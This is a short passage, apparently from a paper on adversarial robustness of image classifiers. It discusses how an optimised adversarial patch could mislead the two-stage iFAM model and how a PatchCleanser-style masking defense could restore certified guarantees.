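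The backgrounds in these tests can mislead a network, but nobody optimised them to attack iFAM. An attacker could optimise an adversarial patch so that the first stage selects it as part of the object and passes it to the second stage, or discards the part of the object that distinguishes it from similar classes. A sticker on the object may not need to fool the first stage, because a correct selection of the object would include it. The hard mask guarantees only that the second stage ignores the discarded regions, and high accuracy on unusual backgrounds doesn't show how the first stage behaves under attack.

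A defender could restore the guarantee by covering pixels before the first stage. PatchCleanser works with any classifier, so the defender could treat both stages of iFAM as one network and run them for every mask. The attacker could then not influence the selection whenever the mask covers the adversarial patch. This would again require repeated predictions, and certified accuracy would depend on how well both stages work on partly covered images.
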